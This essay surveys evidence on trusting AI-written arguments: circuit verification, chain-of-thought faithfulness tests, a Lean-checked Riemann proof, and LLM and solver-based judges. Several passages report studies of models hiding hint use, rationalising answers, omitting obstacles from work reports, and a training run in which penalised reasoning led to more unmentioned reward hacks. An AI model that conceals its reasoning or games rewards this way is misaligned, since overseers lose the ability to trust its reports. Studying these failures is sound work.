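Translating the circuit directly was intractable at the scale of GPT-2. The formulas are non-linear because attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. The solver also has to handle hundreds of dimensions. Somani therefore removed the model's normalization layers, which rescale the hidden states, replaced the attention in two heads with short programs that choose tokens by fixed rules, and retrained only those heads' output. The final circuit has three connections and uses one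 of the heads. A verifier proved in 67 seconds that this circuit chooses correctly between single and double closing quotation marks on 1,280 listed prompts.

Somani writes that "we must build the object we can verify". The proof covers only the circuit in the altered model, so it doesn't establish how the original model chose quotation marks. It also doesn't cover the rest of the altered network, which can do the task another way. With both of the replaced heads switched off, the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right. Somani ran the full model on all the prompts and found that it agreed with the program, but that check isn't part of the proof. There is also a known counterexample outside the listed prompts.

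### The scale of the proofs so far

Gemma 2 2B, with roughly two billion parameters, seems to be the largest language model for which anyone has proved something relevant. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied transcoders and similar substitutes for parts of a model. They used a verifier to calculate the greatest possible difference between a part and its substitute, for a range of hidden states based on paraphrases of a sentence. This proves how well the two components match, but doesn't identify an algorithm.

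The results were mostly discouraging. In GPT-2, the differences grew so large in later layers that, in Ladner and Althoff's view, the features there arguably had no meaningful interpretation. In one of their examples, a slight rewording changes the main features from ones about cultivating a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. Retraining one of GPT-2's substitutes reduced the proved difference by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were certain to stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time. Ladner and Althoff verify each layer separately and haven't yet been able to combine the results into a proof about a whole model.

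The largest network proved to do a particular task is Somani's altered model. Finding the largest of four numbers is arguably the richest task with such a proof, since the proof covers every possible input. The quotation-mark task is closer to ordinary language, but its proof covers only 1,280 prompts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers provable guarantees for circuits in vision models. None of these tasks involves drawing a conclusion from premises. 2-SAT does, but the evidence for that task is statistical.

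Larger models are harder to verify, but a faster verifier wouldn't be enough, because every proof that a network does a task needs a formal statement of the task. Tasks such as "output the largest number" and "output s if the clauses are satisfiable" are easy to state exactly. "Write only sentences that follow from the premises" is harder to state, because somebody would first have to specify formally what each English sentence means. Reverse-engineering was appealing partly because it might cover arguments that nobody had formalized, but a proof that a model always reasons validly in English would need a specification that covered all of those arguments in advance. Writing that specification would be much harder than translating one argument correctly.

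A more modest goal would be to prove that a circuit applies an inference rule correctly to the model's internal representations. For example, given representations of "P" and "if P, then Q", the circuit would always produce a representation of Q. This property is easy to specify, but proving it for an ordinary language model would go well beyond anything proved so far. The proof also wouldn't show that the model had represented the English premises correctly, and some other part of the network might still outweigh the circuit's output before the model wrote its answer.

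## Does a valid argument need a valid process behind it?

Nobody has proved that an ordinary language model applies even one inference rule correctly. How much this matters depends on whether we need to know anything about the process behind an argument before we can trust it.

### Two arguments about trust

Someone who, like de Moura, would check only the finished argument can reason like this:

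1. Whether an argument is valid depends on its premises and its conclusion, not on who or what wrote it.
2. A checker can establish that an argument is valid without any information about its author.
3. So once an argument has passed the check, its origin is irrelevant.

Someone on Shanahan's side can reply:

1. People will rely on many arguments that nobody has checked.
2. The only reason to trust an unchecked argument is what we know about the process that produced it.
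3. Only a process that is faithful to logic can guarantee valid arguments.
4. So full trust in unchecked arguments requires a process that is faithful to logic.

The two conclusions are compatible, since one applies to checked arguments and the other to unchecked ones. People disagree when they apply either too broadly, by claiming that the process never matters or that a checked argument is still suspect if a bad process produced it.

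The first premise on the checking side follows from the definition of validity. The second is true only to the extent that the checker and the translation are reliable.

Shanahan's second premise seems right if "what we know about the process" includes its track record. Suppose somebody checks 300 randomly chosen arguments of one kind from a model and finds them all valid. They can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the model's arguments of that kind are invalid, because a higher error rate would probably have produced at least one invalid argument in the sample. They have learned something about the process without looking inside it. But the check provides little evidence about other kinds of argument, and it doesn't justify the full trust Shanahan wanted.

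The third premise is too strong, as the first of three cases shows.

### A random generator behind a perfect checker

A program that types random symbols does no reasoning. But if a perfect checker discards everything it types except valid proofs, every argument that gets through, now or later, will be valid.

Shanahan could reply that the checker follows logical rules, so using one is just another way of embedding an untrustworthy component in a trustworthy procedure. That seems fair. Both sides want some part of the system to follow the rules, but they still disagree about whether that part must produce the steps or can just check them.

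An imperfect checker's verdicts, like CRV's flags, are less reliable when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a checker accepts every valid argument and one in a million invalid ones. If only one random string in a billion is a valid proof, then only about one in a thousand of the strings it accepts is valid. If a model's arguments are valid half the time, only about one in a million of those it accepts is invalid. An argument's origin therefore affects how much we should trust an imperfect checker's verdict, even though it doesn't affect whether the argument is valid. The calculation assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept an invalid argument from either source, which may not be true if training rewarded the model for exploiting the checker's bugs.

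### A memorised proof

In the second case, a model recites a memorised proof. An example is the standard proof that infinitely many primes are one *less* than a multiple of 4, such as 3, 7 and 11. If you multiply together all the primes in any finite list of this kind, multiply the result by 4 and subtract 1, the new number must have a prime factor of the same kind that isn't on the list.

If a reader checks this proof, it doesn't matter that the model recited it. A reader who doesn't check it still has some reason to trust it, because mathematicians checked the original and models often copy accurately.

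The reader can infer almost nothing from this about the next proof. Suppose the next question is about primes that are one *more* than a multiple of 4, such as 5, 13 and 17, and the model recites the same proof with "subtracts 1" changed to "adds 1". Starting from the list containing only 5, this gives 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, which is 3 × 7, neither of which is one more than a multiple of 4. The theorem is still true, but the argument for it is invalid. Someone who trusted the model because its first proof was flawless would accept this one, though a checker would reject it.

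### An argument written to fit an answer

In the third case, a hint leads the model to an answer, and the model then chooses premises that let it write a valid argument for that answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained to do something similar. One problem is to find the smallest number of swaps that would make the digits of 10001111001110 alternate, or −1 if this is impossible. The prompt contains the answer, −1, and a request for plausible reasoning that leads to it.

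The answer is −1 because the string has eight 1s and six 0s, an alternating string of 14 digits needs seven of each, and swapping digits doesn't change how many there are. This argument is sound whether the model counted the digits first or started from the answer, and readers may not be able to tell from the text which it did. In fact, the researchers trained this model and a comparison model on the same written reasoning and changed only the prompt.

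Now suppose the prompt had given the answer as 3. Any valid argument for 3 would need a false premise, for example that the string has seven 1s and seven 0s. The argument would pass a test of validity, but counting the digits would show that the premise is false. Knowing that the model started from the answer is a good reason to check the premises carefully, but not a reason to doubt a valid argument whose premises have been checked.

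### When a missing premise misleads

Checking the premises is not enough when the argument weighs evidence. In deduction, leaving out a true premise can't make a valid argument misleading about what follows, because no additional premise can undo the inference:

$$\text{if } P \models q, \text{ then } P \cup \{r\} \models q$$

A probability can be calculated correctly and still mislead if the model chose which evidence to include. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working before any trials. Researchers then run five equally good trials, of which two are favourable and three unfavourable. Each favourable trial multiplies the odds that the drug works by 3, and each unfavourable one divides them by 3. All five trials together give odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. A model that has already settled on recommending the drug could mention only the two favourable trials and correctly calculate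 odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.

Every premise is true and every step is valid. The calculation correctly shows that the probability is 90% *given those two trials*. The reader's mistake is to treat this as the probability given all the evidence, which includes how the model chose the trials. If the reader knows that the model would have mentioned only favourable trials, the absence of unfavourable ones from its argument is no evidence that none exist.

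A defender of checking could require the argument to state the premise "these are all the relevant trials". This would help, because the premise is false and someone could then challenge it. But they would have to search for trials the argument doesn't mention, which is much harder than checking the ones it does. A trustworthy process therefore matters considerably more on questions like this than in mathematics. Models do make omissions of this sort. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its November 2026 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

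### Hints that the text leaves out

Researchers have tried to measure how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that changed its answer. In 2023, Turpin and others added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the text significantly shifted the models' answers, but their chains of thought didn't mention it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that Chen and others extended the test to reasoning models in 2025 and found that these models rarely mentioned the hints they had used.

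*CRoS* (2026) explains one way to score such a test. The researchers take questions that the model answers correctly, add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and count how often the model switches to it. The score is the share of these switches in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence. Out of 1,000 answers, the score is 40% if 100 switch and 40 of the 100 chains acknowledge the hint, but also if only 10 switch and 4 chains acknowledge it. The score therefore doesn't show how easily hints sway the model.

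Newer models vary greatly in how often they acknowledge hints. *Lie to Me* cites earlier rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In its own tests of 12 open-weight reasoning models, with six types of hint, rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

These results suggest that the chain of thought is unreliable evidence of the process behind an answer, but they are less of a problem for checking the argument. When the hinted answer is wrong, no sound argument can lead to it, so the chain must contain an invalid step, a false premise or a gap before the answer. A reader who checked for all three would catch the error without knowing about the hint.

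Omitting a hint also doesn't prove that the written steps had no effect on the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This might happen when a model processes several lines of reasoning at once, as Barez and colleagues point out it can, and the text corresponds to only one of them.

### The same answer to opposite questions

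Hint tests are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar behaviour without planting hints. They gave models 4,834 pairs of questions about things like places and films, asking separately whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X. Answering "yes" to both or "no" to both is a contradiction.

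Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the published example it correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the published example of that answer, its stated reason was that "south of" is not meaningful for places so far apart.

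In other cases, the models gave one release date for a film when answering the first question and a different date when answering the second. Both arguments about which film came out later can be valid, but at least one has a false premise. This is the third case, occurring here in response to ordinary questions. A test of validity alone would miss the error, but looking up the date would catch it.

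Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one than on the other, and if the errors matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The low figures are encouraging, but the test detects only one kind of bias, and a model can answer consistently for reasons it doesn't write down.

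It's also possible that rewording a question makes a model recall different facts, with no answer fixed in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is more likely, partly because probes could detect some of the bias before the reasoning began. They don't claim to have settled the direction of cause and effect.

The same study found models using illogical steps to reach correct but unproved answers to hard mathematics problems. When asked about such a step separately, the model that wrote it classified it as illogical. These cases favour checking the written argument, because a reader can find the fault there without knowing why the model made it.

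### Changing the written steps

Changing the text tests more directly whether it determines the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut short a 175-billion-parameter model's chains of thought or inserted mistakes into them. The chain changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

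The model could answer 96% of the easiest science questions without a chain of thought, but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it probably relied on the chain of thought more when it needed to. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later work that also found that reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it for the task. This would be useful if it holds generally, because people mostly want to check reasoning on hard problems.

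However, an answer can depend on the written reasoning without following from it. In one of Lanham and colleagues' problems, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the closest option, but 7.2% is closer to 6%, so the last step was invalid even though the altered text changed the answer.

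A model can also give a wrong answer after a correct argument. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo correct worked solutions to addition problems and asked for the answers. It got 76.8% right, compared with 78.2% when it had its own working. Checking a chain of thought therefore also requires checking that the stated answer matches the chain's conclusion.

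Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, compared ordinary models with reasoning models. They replaced the written steps with randomised ones and, in a separate test, added a wrong suggestion to the prompt. They call the result an ideal causal chain if changing the steps significantly affects accuracy and the suggestion doesn't. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model and task | Original steps | Randomised steps |
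|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, addition | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| GPT-4, multiplication | 81.6 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, addition | 99.6 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, multiplication | 99.0 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, LogiQA | 80.7 | 74.0 |

GPT-4 evidently didn't need its written steps for addition but relied on them almost completely for multiplication. Across all tasks, 30% of ordinary models' results were ideal chains, compared with 63% for reasoning models. Among reasoning models, the figure was 83% for the two trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and 50% for those trained only to imitate a stronger model's reasoning.

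"Ideal" is too strong a word, though. DeepSeek-R1's result on LogiQA counts as ideal even though randomising the steps lowered its accuracy by only 6.7 points, so it still reached most of its correct answers. GPT-4's relative loss on FOLIO was nearly as large, but it counted as no effect because it wasn't statistically significant. That was probably because the test had only 204 questions instead of 600.

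Fu and colleagues also found that randomising DeepSeek-R1's longer "thinking" text made almost no difference when they kept the written steps that came after it. The thinking may still have been useful, since the later steps could already contain its results.

The comparison partly supports Shanahan's side, because it suggests that the right training can make the written reasoning a larger part of the process. It doesn't show that the process is logically valid, because a model could follow its own text closely and still apply an invalid rule at every step.

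*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe can read a model's final answer from its internal activity before the chain of thought begins. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* cites a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that probes applied at this point predict whether the model will use a hint as accurately as a language model that reads the whole chain. But an early answer may be a guess that the reasoning could still overturn. Even reasoning produced after the conclusion isn't necessarily unfaithful, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge. A mathematician, for example, can be sure of a theorem and then write a proof that gives their actual reasons.

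### Penalising what the model writes

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking a shortcut that earns a good score without properly doing the task) reached that reasoning. According to Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

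If those features measure hacking well, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

For those who side with Shanahan, a chain of thought that looks better after training may therefore be worse evidence about the process. Those who favour checking the argument itself can still say that a valid proof is valid whatever the model has learned to hide. But many shortcuts involve no invalid step. A program that passes the tests by recognising them may do what its written explanation describes, and the explanation may omit that the program fails on all other inputs.

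Newer models can also alter their reasoning when told to. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of tests with reasoning chains of a certain length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Disguising the names

Since chains of thought are unreliable evidence about the process, researchers also test whether a model's performance depends on things that are logically irrelevant. Renaming is one example. If σ consistently replaces each name in an argument with a different new one, then

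$$P \models q \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \sigma(P) \models \sigma(q)$$

This is why we can tell that Gilfred the squirgle is splonky. A model that reasons from logical form should handle arguments about squirgles as well as arguments about humans, while a model that recites familiar proofs might do worse on the squirgles.

Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested this with the Natural Number Game, a series of exercises in Lean that build up arithmetic from a few axioms. Li replaced the names of the definitions, operations and theorems with increasingly random strings, so a rule about adding zero might no longer contain a recognisable "add" or "zero". Five models each attempted all 68 theorems five times at each of six levels of randomness, and Lean checked the proofs.

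The general models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, proved significantly fewer theorems when the names were disguised. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which were all trained to reason at length, had no statistically significant loss, though all five models took longer. The general models apparently relied partly on familiar names, so success on the original game was a poor guide to their performance on unfamiliar material, but a better guide for the reasoning models.

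The evidence doesn't quite support Li's claim that the reasoning models "maintain the same accuracy". If the disguise had no effect, GPT-5's scores would still vary this much by chance about 9% of the time, so a small loss is quite possible. The disguised game also keeps the structure of ordinary arithmetic, which a model might recognise. Li reports that no model tried to translate the names back or referred to the usual axioms, but the hint experiments show that a model can use something without mentioning it.

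For the checking side, none of this affects the proofs that Lean accepted, which are valid under any names. For Shanahan's side, it is useful evidence about the next argument, and getting it doesn't require examining the model's internals. But passing a renaming test doesn't show that a process is faithful to logic. Maltoni and Ferrara's letter-counting model would pass, because consistent renaming doesn't change how many different letters a problem contains. A test would have to change the problem's structure to expose it.

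## How much reasoning can be checked at all?

Li's experiment with the Natural Number Game was easy to check because the axioms, theorems and proofs were all in Lean. Few arguments start out in formal notation. AI systems can now write very long proofs in it, and companies can sometimes translate their written rules into it, but much everyday reasoning isn't deductive.

### A proof that nobody fully understands

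On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks and doesn't yet understand all of the proof's arguments. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that on paper it would be far too long for anyone to check.

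A day later, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, announced that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
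3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

These checks guard against most ways of fooling Lean. The checkers read an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

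Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound. Con-leche was brand new. In *Riemann con leche*, its author, Breitner (2026), saw a checker with a correctness proof as the real fix for that year's run of kernel bugs, but he had yet to see an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unprompted.

This is close to an ideal case for checking only the finished argument. The checkers tested the proof itself instead of a translation, so no step could change its meaning on the way into Lean. People only had to judge whether one short statement meant what it should, and experts had done that before anyone had a proof. Nobody understood the whole argument, but the check didn't require that. Mathematicians still want to understand it. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof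 came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Results that still need human readers

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. People have to check the rest by reading the papers.

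OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company had found these problems in an internal audit. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

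The papers are slow to read, and some are badly written. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician who looked up a favourite problem found the paper so unintelligible that a journal editor would have put it "straight into the bin". The model needed the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time for an average result, while experts often take months to review a major one.

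Mathematicians had too much to check even before this. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result they need, so they rely on authors they know and journals they trust. An unreviewed paper by an unreleased model has neither a known author nor a trusted journal behind it. A Lean proof would make both unnecessary for deciding whether the result is true.

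Formalizing a result can take much less time than finding it. OpenAI said that its model spent about 88 hours solving a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and that formalization and verification took another 17. Anyone can run the resulting Lean proof (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*).

In some fields, though, a new result depends on much older work that also has to be in Lean. In algebraic geometry, much of that work was missing until November, when the company Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages. The result is about 16 million lines of Lean, according to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. This should make many more results checkable. But a theorem that uses definitions from this formalization has its intended meaning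 only if those definitions are correct, and there are far more of them to examine than there were for the Riemann hypothesis.

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that one of OpenAI's papers shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Alpöge's proof implies this, so the conclusion is true, but readers still have to check OpenAI's own argument to know whether it works.

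### Testing answers against a policy

Refund policies and admission rules are less precise than mathematics, but they consist largely of rules with conditions. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that tests a chatbot's answers against such a document. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by its developers An, Bayless and colleagues, describes two stages.

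In the first, a language model goes through the document passage by passage and turns it into variables and logical rules. Experts can then correct the rules, which the software also displays in structured English, and test them on sample questions. This review is optional and takes time, but a company does it only once for each version of the policy, whereas systems like LINC translate the rules again for every question.

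In the second stage, language models translate a question and its answer into premises P and a conclusion C. They do this three times, and a solver checks whether the translations agree. If they do, the solver compares them with the policy, M:

- The answer is *valid* if M and P together imply C.
- It is *invalid* if they imply that C is false.
- It is *satisfiable* if they imply neither, so that C may be true or false.
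- It is *impossible* if P contradicts M.

LogicTrack's published scoring rule is unclear about the third case. Here the solver reports that case separately and gives two scenarios, one where the answer is right and one where it is wrong.

An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough, and it says no. This looks right, because the discounted price is $22.50, the fee brings it to $32.50, and the tax brings it to $35.75.

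However, visitors can also pay up to half the price in credits, which cost 60 cents each and are worth a dollar. Using credits limits the discount to 25%, so the price with the fee rises to $38.125. If the visitor covers $15 of this with credits that cost $9, the total is $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, so the visitor can get in after all. The solver found this counterexample, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer valid.

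### What "99% soundness" measures

An and colleagues report that the service is more than 99% sound. They don't mean soundness in the logician's sense. They mean the share of all decisions that are *not* wrongful approvals:

$$1 - \frac{\text{wrongful approvals}}{\text{all decisions}} = 1 - \frac{10}{1689} = 99.4\%$$

The service checked 563 question-and-answer pairs about British government documents three times each. In 1,131 of the 1,689 checks, the answer followed from the document. The service confirmed the answer in 169 of those checks and did not confirm it in the other 962 (85%).

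A checker that never approved anything would be 100% sound by this definition. In the same test, LINC scored 99.9% for soundness, but it confirmed only 75 valid answers and reached no verdict in 696 cases.

The service approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. An and colleagues argue that a company running a chatbot cares less about how often approvals are wrong than about how many of its customers receive a wrongly approved answer. That seems reasonable for the company, but the first figure is more useful to a customer who relies on an approved answer. As with CRV's flags, it depends on how common errors are. If 90% of the answers had been valid instead of 67%, about 98.7% of the approvals would have been right at the same error rates.

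Nobody had reviewed the translated rules in this test. In a smaller study of an airline's refund policy, An and colleagues spent several hours correcting the translated rules. On 62 test questions, wrongful approvals fell from two to none, and the number of valid answers confirmed rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. Only about a third of the questions were held out of the review, so the improvement on new questions could be smaller.

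Reviewers may also need help understanding formal rules. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied the policies that determine who can use what in a cloud computing system. On the hardest part of reviewing a policy change, people were right 39% of the time without help and 93% of the time with a tool that described in readable form which requests the policy allowed.

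### What resists deduction

The airline's policy shows why ordinary reasoning is harder to formalize. Its first rule is that anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated gets no refund. A later section makes exceptions, such as for passengers who were denied boarding. A person reads the first rule as applying unless there is an exception. The translator treated it as always applying, so when someone who had been denied boarding asked about a refund, the two rules contradicted each other and the solver returned "impossible".

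The inference "you didn't travel, so you get no refund" is reasonable until we learn why the passenger didn't travel. An extra premise can't undo a deduction in this way. One can repair the policy by writing the exceptions into the first rule, or by using Catala, a programming language for legislation that An and colleagues mention, which has exceptions built in. Both remedies require somebody to know the exceptions. A policy document lists them, but nobody could list everything that might stop a car from starting or a friend from keeping a promise.

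Another clause offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but leaves unclear whether passengers who waited and then flew qualify. Other parts of the policy require that the passenger didn't travel, so the airline may have meant that here too. A translator has to either add the condition or leave it out, and the solver will give opposite answers for these passengers depending on that choice. The same difficulty arises when solvers look for fallacies in everyday arguments. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* identifies implicit background knowledge as a key challenge in that task.

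The five-hour limit at least avoids a vague word. Suppose the policy had instead promised a refund for any delay that wasn't "short". One could then argue from two premises, that a one-minute delay is short and that a delay one minute longer than a short delay is also short. Applying the second premise 599 times leads to the conclusion that a ten-hour delay is short. Every step is valid and both premises seem true, but the conclusion is absurd. Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. A programmer can avoid the problem by choosing a cutoff, but the solver's result is then about that cutoff, which may not be what the author meant by "short".

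Uncertain premises cause a different problem. If an argument from premises p₁, …, pₙ to q is valid, then

$$1 - P(q) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - P(p_i)\bigr)$$

The conclusion of a valid argument can't be more doubtful than all the premises' doubts added together. With one premise that is 95% likely, the conclusion is at least 95% likely. With ten such premises, it is only guaranteed to be at least 50% likely. A medical argument could therefore be valid and rest only on premises that a doctor would accept, yet its conclusion might be only 50% likely. A program could check the calculation, but somebody would still have to supply the probabilities.

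Formalization can still be useful in these cases because somebody has to write down the exception, the missing condition, the cutoff or the probability. The solver can then show what follows from that choice, but whether the choice was good is a matter of judgement.

### Language models as judges

People increasingly use language models to check reasoning. The simplest method is to show a model the whole argument and ask whether it is correct. According to *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues), this works badly for long arguments because the model overlooks small flaws.

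Process reward models score each step of a solution. In the standard method, people label the steps of many solutions as right or wrong, and developers train a model to predict the labels. This takes a lot of labelling, which developers may have to repeat as the models that write the solutions improve. A cheaper method labels each step by whether solutions that continue from it reach the right answer, but this can reward invalid steps.

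Researchers test both kinds of judge on solutions that people have already marked. In ProcessBench, the judge must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, if there is one. REVEAL covers answers to general questions and distinguishes steps that the evidence doesn't support from steps that don't follow from earlier ones.

Fang and colleagues' own method needs no training. It arranges an argument as a graph, in which each statement points to the ones that depend on it, and has a language model check the statements in order. A statement passes only if everything it depends on has passed and the model accepts the inference. This is stricter than Hybrid Reasoning, where a claim could pass even if it depended on one that had failed. For loosely written prose, where dependencies are hard to identify, the model checks whole paragraphs, with all the preceding text as context.

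Checking an argument in small steps does not guarantee that arguments which pass are sound, despite claims that it does, because a language model still decides whether each inference is correct. Checking small steps also creates more chances to reject a valid argument. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about a third of all valid 20-step arguments.

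An and colleagues tested several judges on the same questions as Amazon's service. Most of the judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

| Method | Valid answers confirmed, of 1,131 | Other answers approved, of 558 | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations that agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
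| One judge | 400 | 35 | 92.0% |
| One judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 92.7% |
| Three judgements that agree | 366 | 30 | 92.4% |
| FACTS Grounding, whole answer at once | 991 | 274 | 78.3% |

How developers prompt a judge evidently matters a lot. The last method, which uses a published set of prompts, approved 49% of the answers it should have rejected, while the single judge in the third row approved 6%. Extended thinking made that judge more likely to approve both the answers it should approve and those it should reject.

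### Measuring shared mistakes

A judge with the same blind spots as the author will miss the mistakes the author is likely to make. Asking several judges won't help much if they all have the same blind spots.

An and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of the second problem. One judge wrongly approved 35 of 558 answers, or 6.3%. If three judgements had that error rate and were independent, all three would be wrong about 0.025% of the time, or on less than one answer in 558. But 30 answers got past all three, so the judgements shared nearly all of their mistakes. Some of these apparent mistakes may instead be errors in the answer key, because An and colleagues made many of the bad answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition, and an answer may still be correct if the condition was unimportant.

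Requiring three translations to agree worked better, removing 17 of the 27 wrongful approvals. But it also removed 148 of the 317 correct ones, while the judges lost only 34 of 400.

Measuring what an author and a judge have in common is harder. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 revised its answers in response to a checker's criticism until the checker approved, up to ten times. When the same model was also the judge, its approval rate rose from 42% to 99.8%. It approved answers to all 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable from the document, while Amazon's service approved an answer to one of them.

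The judges that An and colleagues ran on Sonnet 4.5 with the FACTS Grounding prompts also approved all 14, so the problem may not be that a model fails to see its own mistakes. The judges may have been too lenient, or the two Claude models may miss the same mistakes because the same company trained them.

A better experiment would have two models judge flawed arguments by both. Let $m_{AB}$ be the share of B's flawed arguments that A approves, and so on. The extra leniency towards one's own mistakes is then

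$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(m_{AA} + m_{BB} - m_{AB} - m_{BA}\bigr)$$

Suppose model A approves 12% of its own flawed arguments and 8% of model B's, while B approves 9% of each. A favors its own arguments by 4 percentage points and B by 0, so the average is 2 points. A generally lenient judge doesn't affect this average, and neither does an author whose flaws are hard for everyone to spot, because each raises the approval rates for a model's own arguments and for the other model's equally. Someone other than the two models has to establish which arguments are flawed.

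### Whether a judge is good enough

The table is fairly strong evidence for using judges. With extended thinking, a single judge confirmed 3.7 times as many valid answers as Amazon's service, and its approvals were right almost as often. A judge can also read arguments with vague words and unstated exceptions, which a solver can't handle until someone makes them precise. We already rely on human referees who make mistakes. For a restaurant recommendation or a first draft, an error rate of 7% among approved answers may be acceptable.

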